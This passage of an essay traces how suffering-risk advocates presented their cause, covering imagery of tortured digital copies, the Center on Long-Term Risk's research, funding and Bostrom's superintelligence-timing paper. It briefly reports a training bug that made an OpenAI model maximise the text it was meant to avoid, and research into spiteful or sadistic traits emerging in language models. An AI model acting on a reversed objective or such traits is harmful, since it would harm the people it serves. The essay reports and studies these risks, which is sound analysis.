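He has a better example than Greta for one of the stranger scenarios, in which a small mistake makes an AI that should reduce suffering increase it instead. OpenAI researchers were training a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, and a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could. In 2017, a LessWrong member had argued that a single wrong character in a program could reverse an AI's goals. The bug shows that such a reversal can happen in a real laboratory, though one low-stakes case can't show how often it would happen to a powerful system.

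Baumann published a book, *Avoiding the Worst*, in October 2022. When he discussed its ideas in the Future of Life Institute's *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, the host asked for examples of s-risks. Baumann called this "quite tricky". He said that a specific example may sound far-fetched and that most s-risks are probably ones nobody has thought of. He then gave the example of a future Hitler who sets up a permanent worldwide regime, perhaps with advanced technology.

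Baumann preferred to work on risk factors, a term doctors use for conditions, such as smoking, that make a range of diseases more likely. Political polarisation could be a risk factor for s-risks, because it may help a malevolent person gain power, who would then probably obstruct attempts to prevent s-risks. New technology could multiply the harm, since without it even a terrible dictator could cause suffering only on Earth. On this account the factors are much worse together than separately, so keeping all of them fairly low may be safer than eliminating one.

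He also thought this approach would suit people who find the subject depressing. They could improve political debate or spread better values, and leave the details of worst cases "to people like me".

Many people already want to reduce polarisation for reasons unrelated to s-risks, and DiGiovanni points out that this work isn't as neglected as s-risks appear to be. The advocates' usual argument that hardly anyone is working on the problem is therefore weaker for this risk factor.

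The Center on Long-Term Risk has gone the other way, towards narrower technical questions. One of its two current agendas is about how malicious tendencies, including spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness, emerge in large language models. The center treats a model's "persona" as a bundle of correlated traits that may help predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. As in the idea about dictators, one bad trait is a sign of others. The other agenda is about "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AIs bargain that leave no party worse off than it would otherwise have been. Surrogate goals are an example.

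In its *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 for its work in 2026, including one to three more researchers to study personas. It also planned to develop ways of checking whether its interventions would reduce s-risks or make them worse. LessWrong's list of s-risk writing includes other posts with a similar focus, such as one from 2023 about making AIs less spiteful and one from February 2026 about ideological fanaticism. These researchers study the mind that might cause the suffering, so their work would hardly apply to Matt, who took no pleasure in hurting Greta.

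### Goals that don't sound grim

Vinding argued in a 2022 book on politics that people should judge policies by proxies for future suffering, which tend to accompany it and are easier to measure. One warning sign would be a rise in sadism among the powerful. A forum essay from about 2025, which relies on his work and which he read in draft, turns such warning signs into positive-sounding goals that people with other priorities could share.

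Part of the reason is that people are most easily motivated by goals that are concrete, emotionally close and possible to finish, such as helping a friend. Reducing s-risks is abstract and endless, and success may produce no visible result. So the essay suggests building things, including a healthy community of people who care about s-risks, safeguards against malevolent leaders, AI systems that don't escalate conflicts and a society better at compromise. Someone mainly worried about extinction might want most of these too.

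Althaus and Gloor had compared reducing extinction risk to buying more tickets in a lottery with some dreadful outcomes. The essay adds that making those outcomes rarer improves the tickets people already hold, whether or not they want more. This gives optimists a reason to help reduce s-risks without becoming pessimists.

However, a goal like "more cooperation" is so broad that it could justify almost anything, and someone who pursues it without knowing why may not notice when it stops reducing s-risks. The essay itself warns against treating any proxy as the real aim.

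This approach uses vivid material to keep people who already want to reduce s-risks motivated, not to shock newcomers. The essay recommends inspiring stories or footage of people acting virtuously, which would show rescuers rather than prisoners.

### Where the enslaved robots remain

Fiction still appeared in presentations after 2017. When the Sentience Institute argued for research on artificial sentience in 2021, it noted that science fiction has explored how people might exploit artificial sentient beings, such as by enslaving robots, or by locking simulations into torturous conditions or ending them without concern. These examples take up one sentence in a list of nine reasons for worry. The next sentence turns to human slavery and factory farming as evidence that people are capable of the kind of mistreatment the fiction illustrates.

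The institute opened with a gentle story, a version of Daniel's thought experiment in which chips replace neurons to treat a brain disease like Alzheimer's. Readers can learn from it that a mind might run on chips, and they don't have to picture any torment. The institute also warned that people may easily feel for one identifiable victim, or for something that looks human, and neglect disembodied programs.

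Lima and colleagues (2020) also provided some evidence about persuasion. They asked people online about 11 possible rights for future robots and AI systems. Most respondents opposed most of the rights but supported protection against cruel treatment and punishment. The most effective message the researchers tested gave examples of non-human things that already have legal personhood, such as a river in New Zealand. That message persuaded people without depicting suffering, but the study does not show how persuasive Greta's story would have been.

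In 2024 the YouTube channel Rational Animations released *S-Risks: Fates Worse Than Extinction*, an animated video based on a script that had won the channel's writing contest. Allen Liu was the main writer, and some of the researchers whose work the video cites reviewed the script. Despite its dramatic title and its picture of s-risks as a poisoned timeline in which countless beings have lives worse than not existing, the video has a less graphic introduction than Daniel's. It opens with the question of whether anything could be worse than extinction, then uses the same two scales as Daniel, scope and severity. It repeats his example of a car crash and adds the opposite case, a famous painting lost in a fire, which would matter a little to a huge number of people. Daniel used Greta to show what extreme severity meant, whereas the video's sufferers are a crowd, as they usually were in the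 early texts.

Baumann kept the closest link to the 2017 talk. After his example of the dictator, he pointed listeners to *Black Mirror* episodes for inspiration and more examples. He then added that s-risks needn't resemble science fiction, since carrying today's exploitation of animals into space would be enough. But he mentioned the series again when discussing artificial sentience.

References to hell now appear mostly in the titles of posts by individual forum members. LessWrong's list includes the 2023 question about "AI hell", another from that year about whether an AI might end up torturing people, and an October 2025 post called "AI Doomers Should Raise Hell", which is at least partly a pun. The Center on Long-Term Risk's posts on the list have titles about cooperation, multi-agent systems and fellowships. Titles are a poor guide to what a post contains, but casual readers see them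 first.

### Guidelines, research or readers?

The timing makes EAF's guidelines an obvious possible cause of this change. EAF drafted them in March 2019 and published them that December, the month Clifton posted his preface. They recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks, which is what Clifton's agenda does.

But the order of events doesn't fit this explanation well. The 2017 questions and answers had already dropped Greta, Daniel had already named conflict as a major cause, and the agenda cites proposals for surrogate goals from 2017 and 2018. The guidelines, which Clifton's preface doesn't mention, may have reinforced a change that was already under way.

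Gloor's account of the definition is the best evidence for any influence of this kind, because he helped write the guidelines and said that the change resulted from coordination with other longtermists. It shows that the group changed a central part of its presentation partly to suit people outside it, but not that anyone removed a mention of a tortured copy from a text for the same reason.

The researchers themselves give another explanation. Clifton writes in his preface that his group focused on conflict because it considered s-risks from conflict among the most important, most neglected and easiest to reduce. Gloor wrote in 2023 that he and his colleagues had started with a kind of outcome that would be terrible by their values and then looked for ways it might happen. He thought this invited bias, since people who search for reasons why a risk is likely or severe tend to find some. It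 also left them with scenarios so far in the future that they could hardly tell how to affect them. Shaping the AI systems that people would build next seemed more feasible, but it required technical knowledge that the early s-risk researchers mostly lacked.

Greta's story takes the first approach, since it starts with the terrible outcome. Clifton's territory dispute takes the second. A description of the victim's cell doesn't help someone who wants to know how AIs will bargain.

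The organisation's own statements suggest that the audience changed as well. Daniel was speaking to newcomers at a conference. Clifton's preface names people in AI safety and strategy as the main readers and academics as the second audience, and Clifton hopes that the questions will interest people with a range of moral views. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* says that many promising ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the AI safety community, so the organisation would build relationships with them through "externally legible" research. A study of spite in language models fits that description much better than a story about a virtual butler does.

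Differences in audience can't be the whole explanation either. DiGiovanni and Daniel both wrote for beginners, but DiGiovanni didn't use a story. The Sentience Institute advised approaching researchers and people with related interests before the general public, because the subject was technical, futuristic and easy to dismiss. But the institute also mentioned the enslaved robots.

These explanations are compatible, and the same few people wrote the guidelines, chose the research and decided whom to address. Baumann came closest to explaining a choice of examples when he said that a specific one may sound far-fetched, though he recommended *Black Mirror* about a minute later.

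## Did the imagery win or cost the cause credibility?

In 2017, Daniel worried that cosmic suffering and artificial sentience were well outside respectable discussion, and that funders might find s-risks "just too weird". But he was encouraged by how attitudes to superintelligent AI had changed. Ten years earlier, he said, nearly everyone had ridiculed concern about it, dismissed it or mistaken it for a fear of the Terminator. Now Bill Gates was recommending *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom discusses brain emulations, paperclip maximisers and mind crime. Daniel concluded that a strange cause can win significant support if solid arguments back it up.

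He credited the arguments rather than the images. His example suggests that a famous image can even do harm, since a film about killer robots had made AI risk easier to ridicule. People can use *Black Mirror* to ridicule s-risks in the same way.

His forecast has come partly true. S-risk researchers have found funders and gained some attention from AI researchers, but they remain few, and concern about extinction has grown far more. It is much harder to tell whether the image of Greta, or of any other tortured copy, contributed to either result.

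### Grants and budgets

Two years after the talk, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million, a large grant for a small field in which FRI had spent $28,422 in 2014. According to Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, the grant was part of Open Philanthropy's work to grow and support the effective altruism community, so it was not quite an endorsement of s-risk research. Open Philanthropy shared the value of preventing suffering but was ambivalent about EAF's speculative, suffering-focused work, and would have been even without the imagery of Greta.

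The Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF) review of 2019 suggests that donors weren't avoiding the organisation. It had reserves for 15 months. Its fund for outside projects had made six grants worth $221,306 and still held $600,000, partly because EAF had failed to hire someone to assess applications. If strangeness was hurting the cause at that point, it was probably hurting recruitment more than fundraising.

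EAF also had access to the researchers it most wanted to reach. In May 2019 it held a workshop near San Francisco for 21 specialists in AI safety and strategy, including some from DeepMind and OpenAI. They rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and judged the event about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. These ratings are good, but the organisers collected them from people who had chosen to attend. The workshop's title, "Preventing disvalue from AI", did not mention simulated hells.

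EAF admitted in a review that its work on s-risks had received less engagement than it could have. It blamed the old divide between the s-risk and extinction camps, and didn't mention stories or graphic descriptions. The review was also meant to improve relations with the extinction camp, so EAF might have left out less diplomatic reasons. But it had just published guidelines that discouraged graphic descriptions, and could easily have named such descriptions as a cause if it believed they were one.

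More recent funding is harder to interpret. In an older statement, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists individual supporters first among its major sources of funding. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* records $200,000 in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The wiki lists more than 460 other grants by the fund, for purposes as different as biosecurity and a laboratory for responsible AI, so a grant to CLR needn't mean the donor ranks s-risks above other dangers.

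Other groups interested in digital minds now ask for much larger sums. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sought $3.9 million, partly to start work on digital rights. Rethink Priorities, whose subjects range from global health to digital minds, had a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was hoping for $400,000, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). These figures aren't strictly comparable, because CLR's is the amount it still needed to reach its target budget, and only part of the other two groups' work concerns artificial minds. Still, they suggest that s-risks remain a small niche, even among organisations that take sentient software seriously.

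A donor to CLR today pays mostly for research on how AI systems behave and bargain. Someone could be just as willing to support that work whether they had never imagined a tortured copy or had seen one in *Black Mirror*.

### Journals, a careers site and the BBC

S-risks have also entered academic journals, though in small numbers. Sotala and Gloor's paper describes prisoners and enslaved minds and cites horror stories in its footnotes, but this imagery didn't keep it out of *Informatica*, a peer-reviewed journal. Later papers mostly took up scenarios that don't require a copy of a human being. Torres's 2018 article in *Futures* on suffering risks from space colonisation stressed the danger of constant, catastrophic wars. Marko Kovic, writing in the same journal in 2021, worried about taking wild animals and their suffering to other planets. Steven Umbrello and Stefan Lorenz Sorgner wrote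 in 2019 about AI systems with bodies. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger called in 2021 for a global moratorium on research that might create artificial consciousness.

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, published a page about s-risks in 2022. Few kinds of recognition matter more to a cause that depends on recruiting effective altruists. The page uses real precedents rather than fictional copies, and the doubts it raises about how likely the worst outcomes are considerably weaken that recognition.

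In October 2020, BBC Future introduced a general audience to the idea of a fate "worse than extinction", which its article described as a worldwide totalitarian government that used new technology to stay in power and could never be overthrown. Baumann later gave nearly the same example, a future Hitler, when an interviewer asked him what an s-risk might look like. Rational Animations' 2024 video showed a crowd of sufferers instead of one copied person, so its viewers can't be counted as an audience that Greta's story attracted.

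On this evidence, the image of the tortured copy isn't what brought s-risks to outsiders' attention. Editors and interviewers seem to have found dictators easier to use. But the sample is tiny, and a journalist could have become interested in s-risks because of "White Christmas" and still written about dictators.

### How strange is too strange?

Effective altruists have long argued about whether to make their ideas sound less weird. Supporters say that people give strange opinions less of a hearing, even when the evidence for them is good, and that a movement full of science fiction is easy to describe as a cult. One contributor advised speakers to start with the least odd version of a claim. An advocate for insects might begin with the cruelty of pesticides before proposing to improve the lives of insects in the wild. Someone explaining AI risk might describe a program that follows an instruction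 in a harmful way, and mention the paperclip maximiser later or not at all.

By that advice, Daniel started in the wrong place. If he had begun with factory farming and then asked what would happen if the same indifference spread through space, his audience would have had to accept only one strange idea at a time. Greta's story instead introduced the uploaded mind, accelerated time and digital servitude in the first two minutes. Factory farming has its own difficulties, though, as the forum discussion of his notes showed.

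The objection to softening the message is that people who accept the mild claim won't do the work needed to address the strange one. Someone who worries that a recommendation algorithm may misbehave can give it an off switch or replace it with simpler rules, which would help with algorithms but do very little against extinction. Similarly, someone introduced to s-risks through the example of a tyrant has a good reason to defend democracy, but not to study how AI systems negotiate or whether software can suffer. Anyone who wants people to work on those questions has to mention artificial minds at some point.

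Plain words don't remove the strangeness either. One participant gave the example of saying that a deer suffers when a lion kills it, and that people should act to prevent this. The claim contains no jargon but still sounds bizarre to most people. Jargon can even make an idea seem more respectable, because listeners who don't quite follow it assume it means something ordinary. The same participant guessed that about 50 people in the world could make AI risk sound less weird without changing the content, then lowered the number to 30 after asking some of them to try.

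CLR's abstract style may explain some of its better reception among AI researchers. The term "safe Pareto improvements" sounds like economics, and a reader can find the idea useful without learning that one purpose is to stop somebody from carrying out a threat of mass torture. This is a guess, and another possible explanation is that many of the researchers would want AIs to bargain peacefully anyway. If the guess is right, the abstract style has won acceptance for CLR's methods but not necessarily for its cause.

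### Reasons for staying away

In a 2023 forum post, Drescher estimated that about a tenth as many people worked on s-risks as on AI alignment. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell* names only CLR and CRS as groups that address s-risks, apart from others that might do so incidentally. Drescher and her readers proposed many reasons for the shortage, most of them guesses about other people. The right-hand column of the table is also guesswork.

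| Reason offered | What an image of a tortured copy might do |
|---|---|
| The subject is too sad | Make it sadder |
| S-risks are too unlikely | Make them seem likelier, or sillier |
| Only negative utilitarians need to care | Help a little, since nearly everyone objects to torture |
| Discussing them may encourage people who want to destroy the world | Add to the danger, if EAF was right about rash emotional decisions |
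| The victims won't be people alive now | Make a victim seem like someone alive now |
| There is no clear way to get a job in the field | Nothing |
| Few people have heard of them | Make them easier to remember |

Nobody in the discussion blamed tortured-copy stories for putting people off. The closest explanation was that the subject is sad. One suggestion in the EA Forum version of *Why are we so complacent about AI hell* is that the technology founders who fund much of the movement prefer exciting projects to grim ones, and may lose interest if they hear too much about suffering. Drescher answered that s-risk work mostly consists of writing papers and game theory simulations, which make it easy to forget about suffering. She also tried cheerful descriptions, such as unlocking trades that would let future beings flourish, but thought that an honest speaker would have to follow them with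 a full explanation and that they would, if anything, weaken her own motivation.

The difficulty of finding a job has nothing to do with how s-risks are presented. One reader asked whether a nurse who had read a book about AI should go back to university for another degree, and pointed out that the research organisations turn away most qualified applicants. A nurse in that position could be fully convinced by a speaker's account of s-risks, however it was worded, and still do nothing.

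Several replies suggest that the abstract style also has drawbacks. A 16-year-old said he had tried texts by CLR, CRS, Tomasik, Vinding and Baumann and found them too hard and theoretical. He found it very hard to imagine an AI suffering, and asked for a list of scenarios. Drescher told him that he would probably hear the most convincing arguments in private conversation with people at the research organisations. That may be true, but private conversations can't reach many 16-year-olds. Greta's story would at least have given him something to imagine, although it is easier to imagine an uploaded human suffering than the AI he was asking about.

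Another participant believed that sadists would probably torture AIs, most likely human uploads, for fun, and that this could be far worse than factory farming because the victims could run very fast and in parallel. They thought AIs were unlikely to cause much suffering by accident, whereas Daniel had ranked these two sources of suffering the other way round. This participant placed s-risks second among all causes, and the tortured copy was their main reason for concern rather than an illustration. Their comment gives no indication of where the belief came from.

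The closest thing to testimony about fiction came from a reader who suspected that people who had read *Surface Detail*, Banks's novel about virtual hells, were likely to take s-risks seriously, and that others were not. Some readers disagreed, and one commenter was puzzled. The first reader then explained that he hadn't meant it too literally, and that for him the novel had the only fictional scenario in which anyone had a lasting reason to make digital minds suffer.

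But the novel had also narrowed his view. Its torturers are religious fanatics, so he found deliberate mass suffering hard to imagine outside that setting. He also expected kinder people to step in and save the victims, as they do in the book. A story can make one route to disaster believable while leaving readers less inclined to believe in others, and it can lead them to expect a rescue.

### What Bostrom left out

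Daniel had used Bostrom's book as proof that weird ideas can become respectable, so Bostrom's more recent work is a direct check on Daniel's forecast. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, considering only how long and how well they would live. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

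His simplest model assumes that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeded and cured ageing, he assumes people would die only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would therefore lengthen the average life unless the chance that it killed everyone was above about 97%.

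Bostrom restricts the paper to "mundane" considerations, ones that most educated people today wouldn't find outlandish once they accepted the technology. He sets aside "arcane" ones, including simulation theory, aliens, theology and digital minds with moral status. He considers these relevant and important but thinks they would obscure simpler points. A commenter on the forum version concluded that he had deliberately excluded s-risks for this reason.

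That reading fits the paper in the case of digital victims. Bostrom never mentions s-risks, and he mentions uploads only as a possible benefit, because people with backup copies might live even longer. Daniel remembered extinction caused by AI being treated as a joke, and it is now a mundane consideration. The suffering of digital minds, which is part of Daniel's own subject, is still arcane, twelve years after Bostrom discussed both topics in one book.

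The word "arcane" doesn't explain every omission, though. Another commenter objected that Bostrom ignores a future in which powerful people align an AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. That future requires no digital minds, and educated people easily understand tyranny. Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarianism among the ways a pause in AI development could backfire. But his model of a launch has only two results, success and universal death. It assigns positive values to life both before and after the launch, so nobody in it can have a life worse than death.

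The model is easy to extend to include misery. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI kills everyone, and a further chance *s* that people survive for 1,400 years in misery, each bad enough to cancel *k* good ones. Launching beats never launching only if (0.8 − *s*) × 1,400 − *s* × *k* × 1,400 is greater than 40, so *s* × (1 + *k*) must be less than about 0.77.

| Good years that one year of misery cancels (*k*) | Highest acceptable chance of that fate (*s*) |
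|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% |

Drescher said she would trade one second of extreme suffering for ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of about 1 to 300 million, though she called the figure highly unstable. On her ratio the limit would be about one in 390 million. By contrast, one of her readers thought s-risks only about twice as bad as extinction. The omission could change Bostrom's answer or make hardly any difference, depending on how likely the fate is and how bad a year of it would be. A vivid story about one victim might affect a reader's opinion of how bad that year would be, but it has no bearing on how likely the fate is.

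Bostrom doesn't claim to have settled the question. He makes no policy recommendation, and in a note on the forum version he emphasises that an overall verdict would also depend on other important factors.

One sceptic in the discussion asked the commenter who feared servitude whether the masses would be killed, tortured or forced to work as waiters. The sceptic expected rulers to be mostly selfish, not cruel, and thought that a more concrete account would weaken this optimism. The commenter suggested a few possibilities, such as forcing people to act out a war, but had nothing specific in mind. Elsewhere in the responses to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader proposed presenting s-risks as the permanent and total victory of one's ideological enemies, a bad outcome that people can imagine. So some readers do want a picture of the future they are supposed to fear, but the pictures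 they asked for or proposed were political and involved living people.

### Concern for AI without a tortured copy

Since Daniel spoke, companies and universities have taken up the welfare of AI systems. If people had needed images like Greta to care about digital minds, one would expect to find such images in that work.

The main arguments for AI welfare are quite different from the imagery of tortured and enslaved copies. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have robust agency in the near future. They didn't claim that any system was suffering, but they thought this possibility was reason enough for companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. The AI company Anthropic began a research programme on the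 welfare of its models in April 2025, while stressing that there was no scientific consensus on whether they could have experiences. That August it gave some of them the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, as an inexpensive precaution.

Greta is also a talking program that wants to refuse, but the company's case rested on uncertainty about a product that people were already using, and the remedy required very little. An s-risk researcher has to persuade people about minds that don't exist, in numbers nobody can picture, at some unknown date. Any of these differences could explain why AI welfare found institutional support more easily, so the contrast doesn't prove that images of tortured copies held back work on s-risks. It does show that people can make a case for moral concern about software without such images.

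The two subjects overlap somewhat. In 2019 EAF listed the governance of digital minds, and whether to advocate rights for them, among topics it considered very important but that didn't fit its research agenda. CLR later concentrated on conflict and on harmful tendencies in models. Forethought now wants to study digital rights as part of a wider programme on the transition to superintelligence. Part of what Greta was supposed to make people care about has thus been taken up by organisations that don't describe themselves as working on s-risks.

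Fiction may have helped prepare the public for this imagery, but Daniel can claim little of the credit because far more people watched *Black Mirror* than heard his talk.

### Other explanations

The general rise in concern about AI could account for most of the support that s-risk research has gained. CLR studies how AI systems cooperate and why they develop malicious traits, which many people would now fund for other reasons. EAF's access to leading laboratories in 2019 also came through AI safety. Daniel predicted that solid arguments would overcome ridicule, but AI safety advocates could also point to increasingly capable systems, so it is impossible to know how much support arguments alone would have won.

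The reputation of suffering-focused ethics is a more likely cause of the distrust than the imagery. One reason Drescher gave for people avoiding the topic of s-risks was the belief that only negative utilitarians need to worry about them. Open Philanthropy was ambivalent about the speculation and the focus on suffering. In 2019, Knutsson and EAF argued about pessimism, extinction and academic freedom, and neither side mentioned Greta. Objections to the old definition of an s-risk concerned headaches in utopia. All of these difficulties would have arisen even if Daniel had opened his talk without the imagery.

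The unpleasantness of the subject is harder to separate from the imagery, because a graphic story can make a subject unpleasant. A commenter on Drescher's post described a deep psychological trauma related to pain, found it too frightening to think about s-risks for long, and guessed that some alignment researchers avoid the subject for similar reasons. Yet Drescher's post told no story. It discussed probabilities under a title containing the words "AI hell", and the idea itself was enough to frighten this reader away.

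People repelled by a story rarely explain why, though one reader did complain about fiction in a 2017 comment. These records would not include anyone who left the room in Boston when Matt sped up the clock, or who decided that evening against applying to FRI. They would also not include a listener who thought about Greta for a week and then donated.
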